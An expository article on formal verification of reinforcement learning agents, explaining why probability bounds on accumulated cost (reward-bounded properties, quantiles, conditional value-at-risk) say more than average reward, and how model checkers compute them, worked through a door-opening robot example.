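# Why Formal Reasoning about Reward Bounds Matters for Verifying Reinforcement Learning Agents

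## Background: agents, rewards and formal guarantees

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts toward behaviour that earns more reward. Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving statements about a system from a mathematical model of it, whereas testing means running the system many times and observing what it does. Probabilistic model checking is a form of formal verification for systems that involve chance.

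Reinforcement learning and probabilistic verification both rely on the Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the verification side back to algorithms of the 1980s, whose main purpose was to establish that randomised programs were correct. Costs and rewards were added later so that engineers could also analyse quantities such as power consumption. More recently, the field has moved toward robots and other autonomous systems, and toward computing controllers that meet a specification from the start. A trained agent is an obvious candidate for the older kind of check, in which the controller already exists, because nobody wrote its rules down and somebody has to decide whether to deploy it.

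### A robot at a door

A delivery robot has to open a closed door. A fast try uses 2 units of energy and works with probability 0.8. A careful try uses 3 units and works with probability 0.95. If a try fails, the door stays shut and the robot may try again, using either method.

The door example is nearly the smallest Markov decision process (MDP) that still contains a real choice. An MDP is a model with states, actions and known probabilities for what follows each action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, a function P(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The door has two states, closed and open. P(closed, fast, open) is 0.8, and R(closed, fast) is 2 if R represents energy.

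"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. A robot that has failed four times still has a 0.8 chance of success on its fifth fast try. Real doors can jam, and to account for that a modeller has to add a state for a jammed door.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) works through a larger example, a cooperative board game for small children. The players throw a die and pick the fruit it shows, and they lose if a raven reaches the orchard before they have picked everything. They may choose which fruit to take only when the die shows a basket. The model assigns probabilities to the die throws but not to the players' choices. Such models grow fast: a reduced game with two kinds of fruit has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

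A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. Verification papers also call it a scheduler or a strategy. The simplest kind depends only on the current state and always picks the same action there, for instance "always try fast". A policy may also pick actions at random, or depend on everything that has happened so far. "Fast first, careful after a failure" is also a valid policy for the robot, but it requires remembering whether a try has already failed. In modern reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the state as input. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses a common design in which the network outputs one number per action and the agent takes the action with the largest number.

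When a policy fixes the action in every state of an MDP, the result is a Markov chain, called the induced chain, in which only chance determines the next state. Gross describes how COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies with the model checker Storm, builds this chain. It starts in the initial state, queries the policy for its action, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. The chain therefore contains only states the policy can reach. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of platelet ordering named after the tool, the chain "fully characterizes the observable behavior of the policy". A model checker can therefore analyze the chain's transition probabilities instead of the network's opaque weights.

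Policies with memory are harder to handle. Suilen and colleagues define the induced chain of such a policy with whole histories as its states, so it has infinitely many states. The usual workaround is to include in the state whatever the policy has to remember, such as the number of failed tries.

A path is one possible run of the system, written as a sequence of states. If the robot always tries fast, one path is closed, closed, open, where the first try fails and the second works. Its probability is the product of the step probabilities, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and its accumulated cost is 4 units. Each probability that a model checker reports is the total probability of a set of paths.

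### Reward for training and reward for measuring

Reinforcement learning normally looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The return of a single run is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late counts for about 37% of its face value. "Expected" means averaged over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Discounting keeps the sum finite even when a task never ends: a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

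If the transition probabilities are available, a computer can find the best policy without any learning. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

with the sum running over all next states s′, and repeated substitution solves it. (For the door, R would have to be −2 and −3, since training maximises.) A learning agent usually has no such table of probabilities, only experience. Many algorithms therefore start from guessed values and correct them. After each action they compare the old guess with the reward that actually came in, plus γ times the guessed value of the state where the agent landed, and move the guess a little toward that figure. Others adjust the weights of the policy network directly, in whatever direction raises the expected return. Either way, the quantity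 that training pushes up is an average.

The reward in these formulas is a training signal. A designer chooses it to make the agent behave correctly, and it often combines several terms, such as a bonus for arriving, a small deduction for every second and a penalty for each bump. In verification, rewards are used to measure quantities such as energy, time, money or harm. A reward structure assigns numbers to states or actions, and these numbers add up along a path. Where less is better, "cost" is the more natural word. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the example of counting lost messages in a network by assigning 1 to every transition that loses a message and 0 to all others.

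One model can have several reward structures. *Reward-based properties*, a page in the manual of the widely used model checker PRISM, shows how to name them ("time", "num_failures") and query each one separately. None of them has to be the reward used to train the agent. Often the training reward could not be used unchanged, because PRISM requires non-negative values for any reward that accumulates, and penalties are negative. Gross states that the reward function is there for training and that "verification does not need it". This is true for questions such as whether the agent reaches its goal, but a question about energy does need a reward structure, though not the one from training.

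Some researchers also separate reward from cost during training. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study simulated robots that receive both a reward and a non-negative cost at every step. In their locomotion tasks, the cost is 1 for each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise, and the budget for a run of up to 1,000 steps is 25. The training algorithms use discounted sums, but for evaluation they add up the costs without discounting.

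Verification also mostly sums rewards without discounting, because discounting would undercount quantities such as a robot's battery use. A unit of energy spent on the tenth try drains the battery as much as a unit spent on the first, but a discount factor of 0.9 would count it as less than 0.4 units. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) compare the available software. They call discounted reward the common choice in AI, robotics and economics, and very easy to optimise, but object that it reflects only a limited time horizon. They say verification instead requires reachability and more complex temporal properties. Consistent with this, PRISM added discounted rewards for Markov chains and MDPs only in version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026 (PRISM, 2026), and the plain sum remains the default. A plain sum can grow forever, so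 a check usually stops counting when the agent reaches a goal or after a fixed number of steps.

### Temporal logic and model checking

To verify an agent, we first need to specify what it should do, precisely enough for a computer to check. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing such specifications. Its formulas combine facts about single states, such as "open" or "collision", with operators that describe how these facts follow one another along a path. "Eventually goal", written F goal, holds for a path if the goal is true somewhere along it. "No collision until goal", written ¬collision U goal, holds if the path reaches the goal and every state before that is free of collisions. "Eventually" is the special case of "until" that places no condition on the earlier states.

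Both operators can have a step bound. F≤2 open holds for a path if the door is open after at most two steps, which for the robot means at most two tries. The bound limits only the number of tries, so two fast tries, which use 4 units, count the same as two careful ones, which use 6.

When chance is involved, some paths will have the desired property and others will lack it, and what matters is how much probability falls on the first group. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for exactly that. The formula

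P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ]

is true if the paths that reach the goal without a collision have a total probability of at least 0.99. Gross gives it alongside a second requirement, P≤0.01 [ F collision ], under which the robot collides with probability at most 0.01. They look like two ways of putting the same thing, but a robot that never moves can satisfy the second perfectly and fail the first. Nor is a penalty in the training reward a substitute for either. As Gross points out, a penalty only trades collisions off against progress, and it cannot enforce a limit on their probability.

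A model checker is a program that determines whether a formula holds for a given model. For systems without probabilities, a conventional model checker returns yes or no, and if the answer is no, it supplies a counterexample, which is a run that violates the formula. A probabilistic model checker can return the probability itself. If it finds that a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.82, then the policy meets any required minimum up to 0.82, such as 0.8, but not a higher one, such as 0.9. Given an MDP without a policy, it can compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve, and Volk and colleagues show how to extract a policy that achieves the best one. Comparing a trained agent with this best probability shows how far the agent falls short.

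These numbers come from solving equations. Kwiatkowska and Parker give an example with six states, in which the system has to reach a target without passing through a forbidden state. States from which success is certain have the value 1, and states from which it is impossible have the value 0. The value of every other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each. One of the middle states stays where it is with probability 0.1, moves to a dead end with probability 0.1, and moves to states from which success is certain with probability 0.8. Its value x therefore satisfies x = 0.1x + 0.8, which gives x = 8/9. The starting state leads to this middle state with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the forbidden one, so the system succeeds with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Larger models produce more equations of the same kind.

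Enough simulation runs would also give an estimate near 0.8, with a margin of error. The equations cover every path, including those so rare that ten thousand test runs might never produce one, and their result is correct up to a small numerical error. In one of Gross's experiments, large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks and then corrected them against a dataset of optimal actions. In one run, the correction raised the network's agreement with the dataset to 98.4% but made the network violate the safety requirement. The model checker detected the violation, and the language model repaired the network after one round of feedback from the checker.

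However, the proof applies only to the model. If the real door opens on only 70% of fast tries, a correct calculation that assumes a probability of 0.8 still gives a wrong answer about the robot.

### The average and the single run

Developers of learning agents usually report an average return, and researchers in safe reinforcement learning add an average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give a small example of how an average cost can hide runs that go far over budget. A policy has zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 units in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well below the budget of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the budget. A policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every run would have the same mean, and most people would much prefer it.

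The robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its owner can average the energy it uses over a thousand doors, but on any given day the robot has only one battery for the door in front of it. Even when an agent's average return is good, we need to know how badly a single run can go and how often such bad runs happen.

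## What reward-bounded statements say that an average does not

PCTL can limit the number of steps in a run, but not the reward the run accumulates. PRCTL, which extended PCTL with rewards in 2003, added an operator for average rewards and a way to bound accumulated reward inside the probability operator. The two are easy to confuse, but they favour different policies in the example of the robot at the door.

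### The operators

An expected-reward property limits an average. In the notation of PRISM, the formula

R≤3 [ F open ]

is true if the expected reward accumulated until the door opens is at most 3. PRISM's name for this is a reachability reward. Replacing "F open" with C≤t gives a cumulative reward, the expected total over the first t steps. Replacing it with I=t gives an instantaneous reward, the expected reward of whatever state the system is in at step t. The PRISM manual illustrates these with a disk drive that queues incoming requests. The expected number of requests lost to a full queue during some period is a cumulative reward, and the expected length of the queue at time 100 is an instantaneous one.

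A reward-bounded property limits a probability instead. Its general form is

P≥p [ a U≤r b ]

and Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, define exactly when a path satisfies the part in brackets. As with the plain until, a path s₀ s₁ s₂ … must reach a state s_k where b holds, with a true in every state before it. In addition, the rewards of s₀ to s_{k−1} must add up to at most r. Under this definition the system collects a state's reward when it leaves the state, so the goal's own reward does not count. If the MDP still has open choices, the formula has to hold for every policy, and a variant marked ∃ requires only one. A trained agent has a single policy, so there the two coincide.

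The robot has nothing to avoid on the way, so its formula is simpler. Naming the unit keeps the budget apart from a step bound:

P≥0.9 [ F energy≤3 open ]

This is true if the robot opens the door for at most 3 units of energy in at least 90% of runs.

PCTL's step bound is a special case of a reward bound. If every state has a reward of 1, the reward accumulated before position k is k, so "at most r steps" means the same as "at most r units of reward". With these rewards, requiring an agent to finish within thirty steps limits its accumulated reward to thirty.

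Different papers use the name PRCTL for logics with different operators. In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it for a logic with step bounds and expected rewards to a goal but no reward-bounded until. Ummels and Baier use it for a logic with the reward-bounded until but no expected rewards. When a tool's documentation lists support for PRCTL, it is worth checking which operators that includes.

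### When the robot may never open the door

Suppose one door in a thousand has rusted shut and will never open, and the robot cannot tell which. The expected energy needed to open a door is then infinite under every policy.

The average is infinite if the agent has even a 0.001 probability of never reaching the goal, because Chi and colleagues assign infinity to any path that never gets there. Every other path gets the reward it accumulates before first reaching the goal. PRISM uses the same convention. Infinity is accurate for a robot that keeps hammering at a rusted door, since it uses energy without limit, but the convention also assigns infinity to a robot that gives up after three tries and has used 6 units. Counting only the energy used in failed runs would be worse, because a robot that never tried would have an expected energy use of zero and would rank above every other policy.

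Trained agents sometimes miss their goals, so for many of them the expected cost of reaching the goal is infinite and useless for comparing agents. A modeller can make it finite by counting cost only until the agent reaches the goal or fails, but failures that incur little cost then lower the average. This method can also omit a penalty for failure. Chi and colleagues give an example of a cloud service that tries to recover a failed request, with a penalty of 1,000 on the state in which recovery has failed. If the count stops on arrival in that state, it excludes the penalty, because the state where counting stops does not contribute its own reward.

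The reward-bounded property needs no such correction. A robot that always tries carefully opens a sound door on the first try with probability 0.95. With the rusted doors included, it opens a door using at most 3 units with probability 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949, so the rusted doors lower the probability in proportion to how often they occur.

### Same budget, opposite results

Suppose the doors are sound, and let x be the expected energy a robot uses to open one if it always tries fast. The first try uses 2 units and leaves the robot where it started with probability 0.2, so x = 2 + 0.2x, which gives x = 2.5. If the robot is always careful, its expected energy y satisfies y = 3 + 0.05y, so y is about 3.16. The formula R≤3 [ F open ] is true for always fast and false for always careful.

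If the robot's battery holds 3 units, that is enough for exactly one try of either kind. The fast try works with probability 0.80 and the careful one with 0.95, so P≥0.9 [ F energy≤3 open ] is false for always fast and true for always careful. Both formulas use a limit of 3 units, but their results are opposite.

Which policy is better depends on the budget, so the careful policy is not always the safer one. With 4 units, the fast robot has enough for a second try and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, while the careful robot is still at 0.95. With 6 units, the careful robot also has enough for a second try and leads, 0.9975 to 0.992. With 8 units, the fast robot is ahead again. A mean doesn't show these changes because it doesn't take the budget into account.

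Could the mean at least limit how bad things get? It does, weakly. For any cost X that is never negative, Markov's inequality states that

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a.

With a mean of 2.5, the chance of a cost of 8 or more is at most 2.5/8, or about 0.31. The true chance for always fast is 0.008, since the robot reaches a cost of 8 only if its first three tries all fail. The bound is almost forty times too high, but the mean alone can't give a tighter one, because a machine with a cost of 8 in 31.25% of runs and 0 in the rest also has a mean of 2.5. If we also use the fact that every run has a cost of at least 2, the bound falls to about 0.083, which is still ten times too high.

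Tetteh and Fleming's policy has a cost of 100 in ten runs out of a hundred, which is the highest frequency its average cost of 10 allows. A policy that only just met their average budget of 25 could have a cost of 50 in half of all runs.

An engineer who knew only the mean would have to install 250 units of battery in the fast robot to be sure of having enough for 99% of doors, although 6 units are enough.

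### Quantiles and the worst few runs

That figure of 6 is a quantile. Ummels and Baier introduced quantiles to model checking after colleagues who worked on operating systems told them that, in practice, people often want to swap what is given and what is unknown. The usual check takes a budget and returns a probability. A quantile query,

P≥p [ a U≤? b ],

takes a probability and returns the smallest budget that suffices. One of their examples is the longest a process has to wait, in more than 90% of cases, for a resource it shares with others. Another is the energy a server platform needs at the start so that it completes all its tasks with a probability above 98%, even under the worst scheduling decisions.

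Quantiles and reward-bounded formulas contain the same information. Ummels and Baier prove that P≥p [ a U≤r b ] holds exactly when the quantile for p is at most r. If no budget raises the probability of reaching the goal to p, the quantile is infinite. A rare miss does not make it infinite. If one door in a thousand is rusted, the fast robot's 0.99 quantile stays at 6, because 0.999 × 0.992 is still above 0.99.

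A quantile does not depend on what happens beyond it. In Tetteh and Fleming's example the 0.9 quantile is zero, and it would still be zero if the ten bad runs cost a million units each. Conditional value-at-risk covers this blind spot. It is the average over the worst fraction α of runs. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a distorted mean, an average that weights some quantiles more heavily than others. In symbols it is

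∫ β′(τ) F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with β(τ) = min(τ/α, 1),

where F⁻¹(τ) is the τ-quantile of the return. The weight β′ is 1/α for the lowest α of the returns and zero for the rest. With costs, the bad end is the top instead of the bottom.

For the careful robot, the worst 5% of runs are those in which the first try fails. They cost 3 units plus an average of 3.16 for starting again, so the conditional value-at-risk is 6.16. For the fast robot, the first two tries fail in 4% of runs, which cost 6.5 units on average. The remaining 1% comes from runs that cost 4 units, so the conditional value-at-risk is (0.04 × 6.5 + 0.01 × 4) / 0.05 = 6.0.

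| Question | Always fast | Always careful |
|---|---|---|
| What does a door cost on average? | 2.5 | 3.16 |
| How often are 3 units enough? | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| How often are 4 units enough? | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| What budget suffices with probability 0.95? | 4 | 3 |
| What budget suffices with probability 0.99? | 6 | 6 |
| What do the worst 5% of runs cost on average? | 6.0 | 6.16 |

At the 5% level, the careful policy needs a smaller battery, but its worst 5% of runs use slightly more energy on average. If the battery is already in the robot, the useful measure is the probability of staying within its capacity. Someone who still has to choose a battery needs the quantile. Conditional value-at-risk is useful when going over budget is survivable and the damage grows with the excess, as with money.

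One technical reason the average has had most of the attention is that the mean cost from a state follows directly from the mean costs of its successors. Marthe and colleagues point out that for quantiles and conditional value-at-risk, the successors' values are not enough to determine the state's value. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal probability, A always costs 1 unit, and B has a 0.75 quantile of 100. If B always costs 100, the state's 0.75 quantile is also 100. If B instead costs 1 in 60% of runs and 100 in the rest, B's 0.75 quantile is still 100, but the state's is 1.

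### What a training reward cannot express

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by choosing a training reward whose average is highest for exactly the policies that keep to the budget. Several papers work out how far this can succeed when the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markovian rewards cannot capture every task, whether the designer describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. In one of their examples, the agent has two states and two actions, and should use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do that. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that use the same action everywhere are optimal too. Markovian rewards also cannot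 capture the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent may pick the direction.

Such cases also arise among randomly drawn tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random tasks, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, Markovian rewards could express only some of the tasks. A fast algorithm can identify the expressible tasks and construct a reward for each. Using several rewards at once removes part of the difficulty. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some combination of Markovian rewards. This supports keeping cost separate from reward instead of combining them into one number.

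Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, come closer to the question of budgets. People who dislike risk would often take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher mean. Economists model such preferences by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each further unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate asked whether a second reward function could do the same to the return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, and two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then their returns satisfy

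G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b > 0.

One return is only a shifted and stretched copy of the other, which rules out the standard risk-averse functions because they are curved. A similar result holds for several objectives at once. A single reward can represent a trade-off between them only if the trade-off is a fixed weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it therefore cannot represent the goal of bringing the first average up to a threshold and then maximising the second.

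The theorem about risk covers functions that preserve the ranking of runs. It does not strictly apply to a hard budget, which counts all runs within the budget as equally good, though Skalse and Abate's explanation for the theorem still applies. Some stationary policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state, maximises the average of any Markovian reward, but whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already gained or spent.

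The door example shows this with a budget of 5 units. A robot that tries the fast action first and the careful one after a failure succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. The probability is 0.96 if the robot always uses the fast action and 0.95 if it always uses the careful one. If it picks between them at random, with the same odds each time, the probability is at most about 0.973. The best policy has to switch actions after a failure, but the door is in the state "closed" before both attempts, so no Markovian reward gives the robot a reason to switch.

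How much this matters in practice depends on whether the reward must rank all policies correctly or only make one chosen policy optimal. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking, including the bad policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. If making one chosen policy optimal is enough, a Markovian reward can do it for any stationary, deterministic policy. For example, with a budget of 3, counting the fast try as 3 units instead of 2 gives the always-careful policy the lower average, 3.16 against 3.75. But the designer has to know the right policy beforehand.

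### Adding the spent budget to the state

The limits also depend on what counts as a state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the tasks in Abel and colleagues' results cannot be expressed by rewards that are Markovian in the *same* state space. Skalse and Abate mention a related exception for environments shaped like a tree. Only one route leads to each state, so the state reveals the agent's whole history, and a suitable reward can apply any function to the return. They see little value in this approach because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not work in a different one.

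A more practical version keeps the environment as it is and adds one number to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, a later work on which Abel is a co-author, call this number the stock. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and after each reward r it changes according to

c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1}) / γ.

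Without discounting, γ is 1 and the stock is a running total. If the robot starts with a stock of 5 and energy use counts as negative reward, the stock is the energy it has left. "Closed with 5 units left" and "closed with 3 units left" are now different states, so a stationary policy can try the door fast in one and carefully in the other. An ordinary reward of 1 for opening the door while the stock is not negative, and 0 for everything else, is enough to train this policy. The average of that reward is the probability of opening the door within the budget.

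Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the same device makes stationary policies optimal for many other objectives, including conditional value-at-risk. They work out the conditions an objective must satisfy for this to work, and find some objectives that ordinary dynamic programming cannot optimise even with the stock in the state, although methods that track the whole distribution of returns can. Marthe and colleagues proved that if the state is not enlarged, tracking the distribution allows exact optimisation of only the mean and exponential objectives of the form (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)].

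The expressivity results apply to an agent that does not observe what it has spent and whose training maximises an average, so they do not prove that agents cannot learn to respect a budget. In this standard setup, though, a good return is poor evidence that the agent keeps to its budget, so someone has to check that separately.

### How a budget cuts a run short

Such a check has the advantage that it only needs to examine a limited number of steps. If every step uses at least c units, where c is greater than zero, then a run that reaches the goal within a budget of r units must do so in at most r/c steps. Later steps don't affect whether the formula holds. For the robot, c is 2, so with a budget of 5 units the check needs to consider only the first two tries, however long the robot would have continued.

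An average has no such cut-off, because every later try adds a little to it and a rare, high-cost continuation can add a lot. A tester who stopped each run after 50 tries would record a finite average cost for the rusted doors, even though the true average is infinite. To check the budget of 5 units, the same tester could stop each run after two tries without affecting the result.

The argument requires every step to add to the total. Suppose the robot can also wait in front of the door without adding to the total, and at each step it either waits or makes a careful try, with equal probability. It still opens the door within 3 units with probability 0.95. The formula still has a definite truth value, but no fixed number of steps is enough to determine the outcome of every run. After ten steps, for example, about one run in a thousand has not made a single try.

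Free steps remove the limit on the number of steps only if they form a loop. If every loop in the model includes a cost of at least c, then any stretch with as many steps as the model has states must contain a loop and so cost at least c. This raises the limit to roughly the number of states times r/c. Before Ummels and Baier, the known polynomial-time method for budgets with a required probability of 0 or 1 worked only for models without free loops. Their method handles models with or without them.

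Zero-cost loops are common in reinforcement learning. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks, a robot that keeps to the speed limit could run forever without using any of its budget, so only the 1,000-step cap ends the run. Negative costs would be worse, because a run that had gone over budget could later drop back under it.

### Where the average is the right measure

The case for the mean is strong when there are many low-stakes runs. Suppose the robot opens a thousand doors a day on a 3,000-unit battery that is recharged only at night. That is still 3 units per door, but the doors now share them. Always careful would finish the day only if all thousand first tries worked, which has probability 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 10²². Always fast uses about 2,500 units, give or take 35, and is practically certain to finish. Careful was the better policy when each door had a separate budget, but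 with a shared battery, the policy with the lower mean is far more likely to finish.

This is an effect of the law of large numbers, and it applies to people too. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000. If they were offered the same choice a thousand times and could pool the winnings, they would do much better to gamble.

The two kinds of statement do not really conflict here, because "The robot gets through the day on 3,000 units" is itself a reward-bounded property, with a day as the run instead of a door. Whoever writes the property has to decide which losses can offset each other. If the battery is shared, the robot can make up for high energy use at one door by using less at others, but it cannot make up for running into a person by passing safely through the next nine hundred doors.

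A hard budget also has faults that the mean does not. It treats a run that is one unit over the limit the same as a run that is a thousand units over. Once the budget is used up, the formula is false for that run whatever the agent does next, so optimising for this formula alone does not favour policies that still open the door or stop wasting energy. An engineer who cares about both the budget and the average would limit the probability of going over budget and then, among the policies that satisfy the limit, prefer one with a low average.

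The argument for the mean also requires the runs to be largely independent. If a cold morning stiffens every hinge in the building, the costs of all thousand runs rise together, and the day's total can be far from a thousand times the average.

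## How the bounds are computed, and how hard that is

Adding the spent budget to the state lets an agent learn to respect a limit and lets a model checker calculate how often the agent does so. Once the state records how much budget is left, "open the door for at most 5 units" becomes a question of whether the robot ever reaches an open door, which a checker can answer by solving equations. Tracking the budget also makes the model larger.

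### Unfolding the budget

Researchers call this construction unfolding. Suppose the robot starts with 5 units. A failed fast try takes it from "closed with 5 left" to "closed with 3 left", and a failed careful try to "closed with 2 left". From 3 units, a failure leaves 1 or 0, and from 2 units it leaves 0. States where the door is closed and the robot has less than 2 units are dead ends, because it has too few for another try. The unfolded model has six states, made up of five copies of the original closed state and the open state.

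Checking a trained agent means unfolding the Markov chain induced by its policy instead of the MDP. A policy that does not observe the battery takes the same action in every copy of a state.

The number of copies stays finite because the total cost never goes down. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) points out that a checker need not track costs above the budget, so a single "over budget" state can stand for all of them. A model with n states and a budget of b then unfolds to at most n × (b + 1) + 1 states.

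Costs must be whole numbers for this computation. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, multiply fractional costs and the budget by a common denominator. If a fast try used 2.01 units instead of 2, the budget of 5 would become 500. Costs from a physics simulator, such as motor torque, may have no useful common denominator, in which case the modeller has to round them. Rounding every cost up is safe because it can only lower the computed probability of staying within the budget.

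### One budget level at a time

A checker does not have to store all the copies at once. From "closed with b left", the robot can move only to copies with less left, so if the results for smaller budgets are ready, the result for b follows in one step. Let V(b) be the highest probability of opening the door with b units. Then

V(b) = max( 0.8 + 0.2 V(b−2), 0.95 + 0.05 V(b−3) ),

where V is 0 below 2 and the careful option is available only from 3 units upward. The first term is the fast try: it works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot continues with 2 units less. The other term is the careful try. For a fixed policy there is no maximum to take, only the term for the action that the policy picks.

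| Budget | Always fast | Always careful | Best possible | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | fast |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | careful |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | fast |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | either |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | careful |

The best action depends on how many units the robot has left. With 5 units, it can make one careful try and one fast try, and the order makes no difference. If the first try fails, the robot should be careful if it has 3 units left and can only be fast if it has 2.

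The quantile comes from the same table. It is the first budget in a column where the probability reaches 0.99, which is 5 for the budget-aware policy and 6 for either fixed policy. An agent that cannot observe its battery level therefore needs a battery one fifth larger to give the same guarantee.

Every try at the door uses energy, so each entry takes a single calculation. Models often also have steps that use none of the budget, and a run can take many of these within one budget level. Hahn and Hartmanns handle them with value iteration, which solves the Bellman equation by repeated substitution. For each level, their algorithm copies in the results from the level below, then runs value iteration over the steps that use no budget. The model in memory stays as small as it would be for a question without a budget.

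They compared this with unfolding on five case studies, mostly communication protocols, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes. Three of their cases show the scale of the savings:

| Case | Budget levels | States, unfolded | States, not unfolded | Time to build the unfolded model | Time to solve level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stations sharing a channel | 3,695 | 191.1 million | 96,000 | 1,097 s | 23 s |
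| Seven hosts competing for a line | 229 | 44.7 million | 206,000 | 273 s | 6 s |
| File transfer with retransmission | 630 | 206.9 million | 0.4 million | 826 s | 17 s |

The unfolding times include only building the model, not computing probabilities from it. For the two stations, the level-by-level method took about four rounds of substitution per level and used 66 MB of memory.

Hahn and Hartmanns also tried removing the free steps beforehand through state elimination, which replaces every stretch of free steps with direct transitions so that each remaining step uses exactly one unit. On a larger version of the shared channel, this cut the solving time from 1,270 to 211 seconds. On the file transfer, it increased the number of branches from half a million to 153.7 million, and the method took 205 seconds and 14.1 GB, compared with 17 seconds and 137 MB for plain level-by-level iteration.

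In the process, both methods compute the probability for every budget up to the limit. An engineer whose computer previously had only enough memory to compute an average can now get the whole distribution of costs. The running time still grows with the number of levels.

### Several budgets at once

A robot may have a deadline as well as a battery. The state then has to record both the remaining energy and the remaining time, so the number of states is multiplied by the number of possible values of each. A model with 1,000 states and three separate budgets of 100 units each would unfold to about a billion states.

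*Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2020) extends the level-by-level method to this situation. Each combination of remaining budgets has its own small model, which the checker solves after the models for all combinations with less budget left. It can discard old results once no later combination depends on them. The example still has about a million combinations, so the method mainly saves memory. In experiments with an early implementation, the runs that finished used at most 5 GB, compared with up to 36 GB for unfolding. Unfolding was sometimes faster for small budgets, because it builds only the copies that the system can reach.

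With several costs, a quantile becomes a set of cost combinations rather than a single number. Suppose a fast try takes 10 seconds and a careful one 30. To open the door with probability 0.99, the robot can plan for one try of each kind, which takes 5 units and 40 seconds, or for three fast tries, which take 6 units and 30 seconds. Neither plan is better on both costs, so the quantile includes both pairs. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues extend the quantile computation to several costs and describe the resulting difficulties.

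One policy may also have to serve conflicting goals. Suppose one goal is to open the door within 3 units and the other is to open it within 10 seconds. A fast first try achieves each with probability 0.8. A careful one achieves the first with probability 0.95 but never the second. Choosing between them by a coin toss gives probabilities of 0.875 and 0.4. The pairs that no other policy beats on both goals form a Pareto curve. A trained agent is a point on or below that curve, and its distance from the curve shows how much better training could gain.

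### Why large budgets are hard

The level-by-level method takes exponential time when measured against the length of the written input, as is standard in complexity theory. A budget of 1,000,000 has seven digits but requires working through a million levels, and each extra digit multiplies the number of levels by ten. The method is called pseudo-polynomial because its running time is polynomial in the budget's numeric value.

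The problem does not arise when the required probability is "more than 0" or "exactly 1". Ummels and Baier prove that the smallest sufficient budget can then be found in polynomial time, however large the numbers are. Their algorithm resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path method. It gives the goal states a budget of 0, then repeatedly takes the smallest unprocessed budget and looks for states that can move, or are certain to move, into the region already solved. Each such state gets that budget plus its own cost. The algorithm uses only whether each probability is zero, not its exact value. For the robot, 2 units are enough to open the door with positive probability, but no budget is enough to open it with certainty, because every try can fail.

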